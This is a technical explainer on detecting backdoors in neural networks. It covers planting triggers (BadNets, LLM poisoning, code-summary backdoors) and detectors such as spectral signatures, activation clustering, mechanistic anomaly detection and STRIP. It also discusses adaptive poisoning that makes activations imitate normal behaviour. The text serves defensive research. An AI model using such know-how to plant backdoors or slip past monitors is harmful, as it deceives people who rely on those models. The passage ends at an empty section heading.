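# Do backdoor triggers leave detectable traces inside a neural network?

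## The claim: ordinary inputs, unusual computation

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger, is present in the input. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017. The worry mostly concerns people who download a trained network, pay a company to train one, or train on data that strangers collected, because whoever supplied the network, the training or the data could have planted a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it, since the testers don't know the trigger and have no reason to include it.

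Some researchers argue that a backdoor should be detectable from the network's internal computation. Even if a triggered input looks ordinary, they say, it sets off unusual computation that a detector monitoring the network can flag.

### A stop sign with a sticker

In the best-known case, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a system that finds traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to its training data and labeled them "speed limit". Each picture is a poisoned example, a training example altered to teach the model the backdoor. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

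The trained system labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) exclude inputs from the target class when calculating this rate, because a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it would be labelled "speed limit" anyway. On clean pictures, the system's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same system trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the system labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

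A buyer who tests this system on clean pictures will find little wrong. The average accuracy hides a drop on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the buyer would need an honestly trained version of the same model to notice it. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and it is ambiguous unless the total is stated. Suppose a training set has ten classes of 1,000 pictures each, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned pictures to one class. The poisoned pictures make up about 1% of the whole set but about 9% of the target class. Authors report both kinds of figure, and the larger one applies to a detector that examines one class at a time.

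### Why the input gives so little away

A defender who doesn't know that the trigger is a yellow square can only search for inputs that are odd in some general way. Many real road signs have stickers, graffiti, mud or snow on them, so a filter strict enough to reject the yellow square would also reject many harmless pictures.

Other triggers are more ordinary still. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that used a pair of black-framed glasses as its trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes triggers for language models that range from single phrases to combinations of phrases to concepts, which depend on the text's meaning rather than fixed wording. Some triggers are easier to spot. The poisoned film reviews in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen,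 Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) ended with a run-together nonsense signature that a spelling checker might have caught, but defenders can't count on triggers being so obvious.

In the street-sign case, stickers and speed-limit signs are both common, and the fault is that the sticker makes the network read the sign as a speed limit. A person looking at the picture would see the mistake at once, but these systems are meant to run without anyone looking.

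### The same label for a different reason

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function: aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the input. Training fixes the weights w and the constants b, while the numbers aᵢ, called activations, depend on the input. Authors also call the activations the network's internal or latent representation. For one picture, a layer may have perhaps several thousand activations, so one can treat each picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions and ask which pictures lie close together.

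Chen and colleagues gave an early, clear version of this reply. When the network labels a genuine speed-limit sign, it responds to features it has learned to associate with speed limits. When it gives a stickered stop sign the same label, it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. They wrote that "this difference in mechanism should be evident in the network activations".

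The stickered stop sign and a clean stop sign produce different outputs. Since the last hidden layer determines the output, their activations in that layer must differ. The stickered stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign produce the same output. Many different sets of activations lead to that output, so the two images could differ in that layer but don't have to. The assumption that clean and poisoned examples with the same label do lie apart in activation space is called latent separability. Most detectors that work on activations rely on some form of it.

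Gu and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the street-sign system. Three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual features) became active if and only if the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. But they found these groups by averaging over many pictures and comparing clean pictures with triggered ones, which they could do because they had planted the trigger themselves.

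### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu generalized the reply in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. It might predict that a diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are identical, but the model's owner wants to tell the two situations apart. Christiano and Xu suggest collecting situations known to involve no tampering and finding the explanation for the model's predictions on those, the "normal reason". For each new input, one then checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction.

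Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produced by unusual internal means. It should flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles in an unusual way, but not a strange input that it handles in the usual way. More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it favours "speed limit", and let D be a set of inputs on which f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

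A numerical example illustrates their sketch of a method. Suppose a sign classifier has four separate reasons for answering "speed limit". On the training pictures, the printed numerals account for 70% of those answers, the shape of the sign for 29.2%, the layout of a temporary roadworks sign for 0.4%, and a yellow square for 0.4%. The defender can't tell which reasons are bad but believes that bad ones account for less than some share ε, say 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the answers is then "plausibly good". For each new picture, the defender looks for the plausibly good set that explains the answer least well. Numerals and shape together cover 99.2%, but they don't explain why the classifier answers "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it, so the detector flags that picture.

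In the same example, the detector also wrongly flags a genuine roadworks sign, because that layout is as rare as the sticker. It would accept the sticker as normal if the attacker had poisoned enough pictures for the sticker to account for 10% of the answers, because every plausibly good set would then have to include it. ARC requires ε to exceed the true share of bad reasons, and the defender has to ensure this by preparing the data carefully.

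The weak point of the proposal is the word "reason". Christiano and Xu said they did not yet have an adequate notion of an explanation. In a later post, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and several collaborators call finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. Practical detectors use something measurable instead, usually a statistic of the activations. Backdoors are the favoured test because the experimenter knows which inputs are triggered, but anomaly detection has a wider aim. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that it makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises, whereas backdoor detection usually assumes a rare codeword or pattern.

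### Three strengths of the claim

"The difference shows inside the network" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

- **(a)** Triggered inputs differ internally from clean ones.
- **(b)** Someone who has never seen the trigger can find the difference.
- **(c)** Someone can still find it when the attacker designed the poisoning to hide it.

Claim (a) must mean that the activations from triggered inputs, as a group, differ from those of clean inputs with the same label by more than the clean ones differ among themselves. A difference between two individual inputs is not enough, since two different pictures nearly always produce different activations. An experimenter can test the claim by planting a backdoor and comparing the activations of triggered and clean inputs. The dedicated neurons in the street-sign system support only claim (a).

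A defender needs claim (b) to hold. Some genuine pictures of speed-limit signs are taken at night, some in snow, and some from a steep angle, and each of these conditions affects the activations in its own way. The defender has to pick out the sticker's effect without knowing that stickers matter. Jenner notes that this would be ordinary supervised learning with labelled triggered inputs, but the defender doesn't have those labels.

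Claim (c) adds an attacker who knows the detector and can use adaptive poisoning, which is designed to weaken the traces the detector relies on. Lyons Keenan and colleagues regard this as a vulnerability shared by every activation-based method, because attackers can make a model misbehave while its activations imitate the normal pattern. The 2022 proposal had already described a similar contest, in which the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Christiano and Xu thought winning could be quite difficult for the defender, and that being confident of a reliable win would be significant evidence about our ability to tell mechanisms apart. Establishing (c) would also establish (a) and (b), but (a) does not imply (b), and neither implies (c). A striking plot of separated activations is evidence for (a), but is easily mistaken for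 evidence of the stronger claims.

### Where the defender stands

A defender's chances also depend on what the defender holds, and there are three common positions.

A defender who holds the training set trains the model on data that others supplied. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, the attacker can alter some of the examples and their labels but can't touch the training process or the final model. The defender already has triggered inputs, unmarked among the rest. They can examine the whole dataset at once, remove suspicious examples and retrain. Chen and colleagues needed no clean reference data for this.

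A defender may have only a finished model and a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, with no triggered input to study. The attacker may have run the entire training process, and Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to set the weights by hand. The defender can try to decide whether the model contains a backdoor at all, which Christiano and Xu call detecting it "at rest", or can use the trusted set to record what normal processing looks like and wait for a triggered input to arrive. Christiano and Xu expect recognising a triggered input once it has arrived to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor at rest.

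A defender who watches inputs arrive one at a time must judge each as it comes, often quickly. Guo and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a slow detector is of little use. In the offline setting described by Johnston and colleagues, the detector can learn from both trusted data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs. In their online setting, it has only trusted data and must catch the odd behaviour the first time it occurs. Defenders' access to the model also varies. In *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, the defender sees only the predicted label for each query, not the activations, so it must infer any internal difference from how the labels change.

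The positions overlap in practice. For example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider a defender who has the weights and a small trusted set and uses them to judge inputs at run time.

### Two senses of rare, and how to score a detector

People call triggers rare without saying whether they mean rare in training or rare in use. Rarity in training depends on the poison rate, the share of training examples the attacker has poisoned. Rarity in use depends on how often the trigger appears in the deployed model's inputs. A trigger can be rare in one sense and common in the other. An attacker could poison a tenth of the training pictures and then put a sticker on one stop sign on one afternoon. The glasses attack on face recognition needed a poison rate of only about 0.01% to succeed more than 90% of the time, and if any pair of black-framed glasses activated it, the trigger would appear every day.

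A handful of poisoned examples is hard to find in a training set because it hardly forms a group that stands out. Triggers are also rare in use, so a defender who screens incoming inputs can get far more false alarms than real detections. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. Most detectors flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms. If a camera system sees a million signs, ten of them triggered, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms for at most ten real detections.

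AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can be misleading when triggers are rare in use. If a detector scores 2% of clean signs above every triggered sign and the other 98% below, its AUROC is 0.98. But any threshold that catches a triggered sign also flags that 2%, which is about 20,000 in every million signs.

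## Experiments on poisoned training sets: spectral signatures and activation clustering

In 2018 two groups of researchers built detectors for defenders who have the training set. Both trained a network on the suspect data, letting it learn the backdoor, and then relied on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form distinguishable groups in the network's activations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the direction in which a label's activations varied most. Chen and colleagues sorted the activations into two clusters.

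### The spectral method step by step

The attacker can alter the data and knows the network's design and training procedure. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect set.
2. Run every training example through it, record the activations R(x) at one late layer, and group them by label.
3. For each label, compute the average activations R̂ and subtract them from those of each example.
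4. Stack the centred activations into a matrix with one row per example and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the examples vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Discard the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 × ε from each label, where ε is the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.
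7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose each picture has only two activations. Under one label, 95 clean pictures scatter around the point (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and five poisoned pictures scatter in the same way around (10, 0). The average of all 100 pictures is (0.5, 0). Their variance is 1 vertically but 5.75 horizontally, because the poisoned group lies far to one side, so v is horizontal. A poisoned picture at the centre of its group scores 9.5², or about 90. A clean picture two standard deviations from its own centre scores at most 6.25.

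In this example, the method would fail if both groups had a vertical standard deviation of 3, as might happen with speed-limit signs that vary a lot between day and night. The vertical variance would then be 9, v would be vertical, and the poisoned pictures would score no higher than the clean ones.

The defender doesn't know the target class, so the algorithm discards examples from every label and removes many clean ones. Tran and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with ten labels and 5,000 training images for each. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images discards 750 per label, or 7,500 in all, at least 7,000 of them clean.

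### When the lemma guarantees separation

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma that gives one condition under which the method must work. Let D be the distribution of a label's clean activations, with mean μ_D, and let W be the distribution of the poisoned ones, with mean μ_W. Here ε is the share of the label's examples that are poisoned. (In ARC's proposal the same letter stood for the share of bad reasons.) Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

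‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold t separates the groups along v. Fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie farther than t from the overall mean, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie nearer than t.

The proof uses the difference between the two means, Δ. Mixing the groups adds a variance of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ to the ordinary variance within each group. When the condition holds and ε is small, this extra variance is nearly six times the largest variance within either group, so the direction of greatest spread, v, must point roughly along Δ. The proof shows that v captures at least two-thirds of the squared gap, which puts the means at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. Here it implies that at most a share ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along v, so a cut about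 halfway between the means misplaces at most about that share of each group.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is loose. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, it allows up to about 240 clean images above the threshold, almost as many as there are poisoned ones.

For ε = 5%, the squared gap must be at least 120σ², so the means must be at least about 11σ apart. For ε = 0.3%, or 15 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the squared gap must be at least 2,000σ², a distance of about 45σ. The required gap is proportional to 1/√ε, so it is ten times larger when poisoned images are a hundred times rarer.

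That is a problem for the defender if attackers need very few poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This training text has no labels, so a defender would have to treat all of it as one group. If each token counts as an example, the lemma requires a gap of about 410σ for the smallest model and about 1,900σ for the largest, almost five times as much for the same number of poisoned documents.

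Detection may still be possible at such rates, because the lemma's condition on the gap is only shown to be sufficient. Tran and colleagues also say that they did not try to optimise the constant 6.

### The experiments did not meet the condition

Tran and colleagues published figures for two of their attacks that allow a rough check. One attack added a grey pixel to images of planes and labeled them "bird", and the other added a brown pixel to images of cars and labeled them "cat".

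In the bird class, the gap between the average activations of the clean and poisoned images seems to be about 4σ, whereas the lemma requires 8.1σ at this poison rate. Adding the poisoned planes shifted the class's average activations by 6.19, which should equal the poisoned share times the gap. The attack seems to have used 500 poisoned images beside the 5,000 clean ones, since Tran and colleagues note that 250 were too few for these two triggers. The poisoned share is then one eleventh and the gap is about 68. The top singular value of the clean birds' centred activations is 1,194. Squaring it and dividing by 5,000 gives a variance of 285, so σ is about 17. The same calculation for the cat class gives a gap of about 5.6σ.

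The check depends on some assumptions, but the guarantee fails under every plausible alternative. The singular values are those of the activation matrix according to the paper's text, but those of its covariance matrix according to a caption. If the caption is right, the gaps shrink to about 2σ and 2.5σ. If the attacks did use 250 poisoned images, both gaps are still too small, though the cats' gap only narrowly. The lemma's σ must also cover the spread of the poisoned images, which the published figures leave out, and a larger σ would put the gaps even further below the required size.

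The finite-sample version of the lemma is even stricter. Its constant is 10 instead of 6, and it needs on the order of d log n / ε examples, where d is the number of activations and n the number of examples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 set-up in *SPECTRE* and counted 4,096 activations per image. With one eleventh of the class poisoned, d/ε alone is about 45,000, while the class has 5,500 images.

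The guarantee can't explain why the detector worked so well on CIFAR-10, but the mechanism described in the lemma still helps. In the bird class, the gap between the clean and poisoned groups adds a variance of about 384 along the line between them, compared with 285 in the clean birds' most variable direction. In the cat class, the figures are about 539 and 207. The published singular values fit this picture closely. Poisoning raised the cat class's top value from 1,017 to 1,884, and the new second and third values, 1,031 and 914, are close to the old first and second, 1,017 and 892. In both classes, a new direction of large variation has appeared at the top of the list, and the old ones have each moved down a place.

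This suggests a looser rule than the lemma's, with the poisoned group starting to determine v roughly when ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² exceeds σ². The gap this requires still grows as the trigger becomes rarer, from about 3.5σ when one eleventh of the class is poisoned to 4.6σ at 5% and 18σ at 0.3%. A gap that large doesn't guarantee a clean split.

Hayase and colleagues found that real activations often behave like the failing version of the two-activation example. Clean images varied much more in some directions than in others, and the direction that separated the poisoned images was commonly one in which clean images varied little. They estimated the mean and covariance of the clean examples with methods that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescaled the activations so that clean examples varied about equally in every direction. This made the poisoned group stand out again.

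### What the spectral method found on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues planted backdoors by putting a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) on images from one class and labeling them as another. They added 250 or 500 of these images to the 5,000 in the target class, which they describe as poison rates of 5% and 10%. Their main results cover eight attacks at each rate.

Before removal, the attack success rate ranged from 74.2% to 99.9%. One round of removal eliminated every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the networks gave triggered images the target label at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, so discarding thousands of clean images did little harm.

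The activations were essential to this result. For 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues plotted three simple measures, once on the raw pixels and once on the activations:

- the length (norm) of each vector;
- its correlation with a random direction;
- its correlation with the top singular vector.

Only the top singular vector of the activations clearly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. The norms of the activations differed somewhat but overlapped a great deal. The top singular vector of the raw pixels also failed to separate the images, even when Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and shifts they normally used in training. They reason that training pushes a network to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone strongly predicts the label, so the poisoned images move away from the clean ones as they pass through the layers.

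Another experiment merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets", which was meant to make detection harder by making the clean examples more varied. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs when poisoned cars were labelled as pets, and left at most six when poisoned pets were labelled as cars. A second type of network, VGG, gave similar results at the 10% poisoning rate.

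The experimenters had information that a defender would lack. They report results for the layer where removal worked best on average, which they could identify only because they had planted the poison. They say the method also succeeded at many of the later layers, so the choice of layer probably matters less than it might. They also used the number of images they had poisoned to decide how many to discard.

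Results were weaker on other image datasets. *PiDAn* (2022), a paper that proposes a rival defence, tested spectral signatures by discarding the 15% of examples with the highest spectral scores. This removed fewer than half of the poisoned images in ILSVRC2012, a large collection of photographs, and fewer than 30% in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. After retraining, the backdoors still worked at high rates.

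### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also trained a network on the suspect data first. They then ran the training examples through it, kept only the activations of the last hidden layer, and grouped them by label. Including earlier layers made detection worse on the handwritten digits, presumably because those layers respond to edges and other low-level features mostly unrelated to the poison.

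Distances become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates, so Chen and colleagues reduced the activations to ten numbers per example. They used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well. They then applied k-means clustering with two clusters. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

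"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" first tests its method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers added a trigger to some images of each digit and labeled them as the next digit, so that poisoned images made up 10% of each class. Clustering the network's activations correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

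Accuracy is a poor measure here because a defender who called every image clean would score 90%. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned images that the detector catches with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. It was 99.96% for the activations and 15.8% for the raw pixels. The gap narrows when more of the images are poisoned. At 33% poisoned, clustering the raw pixels reached an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 86.4%.

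Chen and colleagues also detected every poisoned image in a traffic-sign set, with either 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. They could not test lower rates because the network did not learn the backdoor when 10% or less of the class was poisoned.

The text experiment used a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The poisoned examples, which made up 10% of the negative class, were positive reviews with the signature phrase added at the end and the label "negative". Clustering split that class into 4,798 clean and 479 poisoned reviews without error. Chen and colleagues then summarised each cluster by its most typical words. In the smaller cluster, the signature appeared beside words such as "good", "fun" and "funni" (a shortened form of "funny"), which would be unexpected in negative reviews. A defender could have found the signature this way without knowing about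 it beforehand.

The method also worked when a class contained varied images. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The algorithm separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy instead of splitting the class by digit. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell a 5 from the merged class, but not a 7 from an 8. Consistent with this, the poisoned activations lay close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s.

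If that is right, the detector relies heavily on the mislabelling. Much of the signal comes from the fact that the network still represents a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, and the sticker itself may contribute little. Poisoned images that really belong to the target class would stand out much less.

### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

The k-means algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class is poisoned, so Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. They tested each on poisoned and clean versions of the same classes.

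**Exclusionary reclassification** means training a new network without the suspect cluster, then using that network to classify the cluster's examples. If l is the number of examples that receive their training label and p is the number that receive the most common other label, a ratio l/p below 1 suggests poison. For example, the new network should classify mislabelled stop signs as stop signs, which also reveals the class the poisoned examples came from.

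Comparing the **relative size** of the clusters needs no further training. If an attacker has poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster should hold about 15% of the examples, while a clean class should split more evenly.

The **silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b the average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the two clusters hardly differ. A high score suggests two real populations, so the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

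The table gives some of the values that Chen and colleagues found, with the poisoned version of each class before the clean one.

| Class | Reclassification ratio l/p | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0 / 8.92 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
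| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Reclassification correctly identified every class as poisoned or clean, and no ratio came near the threshold of 1. Chen and colleagues recommend the method, though it requires a training run for each suspect cluster. Cluster size is less reliable. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71 and the clean images of the digit 4 split 30 to 70, so a size cut-off could separate them only by a very narrow margin.

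The silhouette score is even weaker. Warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, and the poisoned digit 2 scored 0.10, lower than the clean digit 1. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 but admit that it may not always be right. A trusted set would help by letting the defender measure what clean classes normally score. In *PiDAn*'s tests, a threshold of 0.10 caught more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged about half of the clean ones, and higher thresholds missed more of the poisoned ones.

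*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes combining the two methods for medical images. It adds a threshold because two-way clustering otherwise reports a spurious minority group in every clean class. The threshold doesn't remove all false alarms, so the evaluation includes training sets with no poison. The combined method can also flag only the examples that both detectors pick out, which shortens the list but cannot increase the number of poisoned examples caught.

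After finding the poisoned images, Chen and colleagues repaired the digit classifier by correcting their labels and continuing to train. This took 14 passes through the relabeled images, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train from scratch. In a model trained on data that was 33% poisoned, error rates fell from 31–35% to 1.6% or less.

### Settings for the spectral method in code models

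The early experiments used small classifiers. The spectral method also has several settings that a defender must choose without knowing which values will work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these settings matter for models that write short English summaries of Python functions. The backdoor made a model give the same false summary, that the function loads safely from disk, whenever a trigger appeared in the code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training set poisoned.

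The researchers tried three kinds of trigger, each at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set. They ran 28 versions of the detector on each of the nine attacks, 252 experiments in all. The versions differed in the number k of singular vectors used for scoring (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data discarded (10% or 15%). Tran and colleagues had used only the top singular vector, while earlier work on code had settled on k = 10 and discarded a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poison rate.

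The next table compares that usual setting with the best one Le and colleagues found. It shows the attack's success after removal and retraining, which they define over the poisoned examples that the detector missed.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same inserted code every time | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Inserted code that varies at random | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
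| Changes fitted to each function | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

The best setting reduced the attack's success in five of the nine cases. Le and colleagues count six improvements and report an average reduction of 41.67 percentage points. They divided the total reduction by six, but dividing it by the five actual reductions gives 50 points. Either way, results at the usual setting had greatly understated how well the spectral method can work. But Le and colleagues chose the best setting after seeing the results. A defender would have to guess, and no single setting was best in every case.

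The clearest pattern is that a large k worked much better at the 1% poison rate, where the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when k was 10 or more and 97.8% of the time when k was 3 or less. This fits the variance calculation above, because a small poisoned group adds too little variance to produce the top direction and so leaves its trace in a lower-ranked one. At higher poison rates a small k did slightly better. Attack success averaged 76% with a small k and 82% with a large k at the 5% rate, and 90% and 92% at the 10% rate. The confidence intervals overlap widely at these higher rates, so the evidence for preferring a small k is weak.

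To choose k, a defender needs some idea of the poison rate. Le and colleagues suggest checking the model's test score when the test data come from the same poisoned source. A heavily poisoned model then scores well above published results because it reproduces the planted summaries. At a 10% poison rate, its score on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26. At 1%, the increase was hardly noticeable.

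The study also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that a detector removes, was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived, although many researchers report it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.31, where 1 would mean that they rank the settings identically. The share of clean examples among those that the detector keeps did better, at 0.76. Still, in one case at the 5% rate, 99.83% of the remaining data was clean and the attack succeeded 28% of the time. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the 57 poisoned images left in the worst run made up over 1% of their class and did not bring the backdoor back. Defenders cannot compute either measure in practice, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned.

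Le and colleagues found that ordinary variation in the code partly explained why the detector missed some poisoned functions. The detector tended to miss longer functions with more branches and loops when it used activations from CodeBERT, and shorter, simpler ones when it used activations from CodeT5.

The last experiment was a small test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at the 1% poisoning rate. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but left it at 100% for the third. These round fractions suggest that each figure was based on few poisoned examples. The share of clean data kept was almost the same in both settings. The test is weak evidence that the pattern carries over to newer models.

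### What the defender gains from holding the poisoned data

Claim (a) is well supported for the backdoors in these two early studies, in both image and text classifiers. For images, the difference was much clearer in the activations than in the pixels.

The experiments also support claim (b), because neither detector requires knowledge of the trigger. But the defender must guess how much data to discard or do extra training runs, and the poisoned group must be large enough to affect the statistics. When Hayase and colleagues added only 125 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, neither method removed the backdoor. Adaptive poisoning can weaken the traces further.

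Both methods also need access to many poisoned examples. In the cat class, the top singular vector exposed the poisoned car images because the data contained 500 of them. A defender with only a finished model and a trusted set can't find that direction the same way, because the top singular vector of clean cat images is the direction in which ordinary cats vary most.

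## Tests on single inputs at run time: entropy under perturbation

A defender with only a finished model and a trusted set has no poisoned examples to compare, but can still test each input as it arrives by altering it, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector on this idea. It assumes that the attacker may control the whole training process, and that the defender sees only the model's output probabilities and has a small set of clean images.

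### Blending the input with clean images

Gao and colleagues first illustrate the method with a classifier of handwritten digits. They poisoned 600 of its 50,000 training images by adding a small square in the bottom-right corner and labelling them "7". The trained model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of triggered digits as 7. They then superimposed other digits on a clean 8, and the model's prediction varied with the digit they added. When the 8 carried the square, the model predicted 7 every time, because the square survived the blending and outweighed the rest of the image.

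The detector turns this into a score:

1. Draw N clean images at random from the trusted set and superimpose each on a copy of the incoming image.
2. Run the N blended copies through the model and record the probabilities y₁, …, y_M that it gives to the M classes for each copy.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of each copy's prediction, Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.
4. Average the results, H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ.
5. Flag the input if H is at or below a threshold.

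Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. It is 0 when one class gets all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all M classes get equal probability.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", and the defender makes two copies of each sign, blending each copy with a different clean picture. For a clean stop sign, the model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the first copy and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the second. The entropies are 1.5 and 1 bits, which average 1.25. For a stop sign with the yellow square, the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.98 on one copy and 0.99 on the other, and splits the rest evenly. The entropies are about 0.16 and 0.09 bits, which average 0.13. A threshold of 0.3 bits would flag only the sign with the square.

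The formula for H measures how unsure the model is about each copy separately, although Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes across the copies. If the model labeled the first copy "stop" and the second "warning" with complete confidence, H would still be 0. The score works because superimposing two pictures usually leaves a model unsure. A model that stayed confident on blended pictures would produce false alarms.

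### Setting the threshold without a triggered input

The defender computes the entropy H for clean images from the trusted set, assumes the values follow a normal distribution, and sets the threshold at the percentile that matches a chosen false-alarm rate. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so a 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues report.

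The normal curve used to set the threshold extends below zero, which is impossible for entropy. In the digit model with the square trigger, the clean mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so zero lies only 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. Any false-alarm rate under about 0.4% would require a negative threshold, and no input's entropy could fall below it. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem at 0.05% and dropped that setting.

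### Results on digits, objects and road signs

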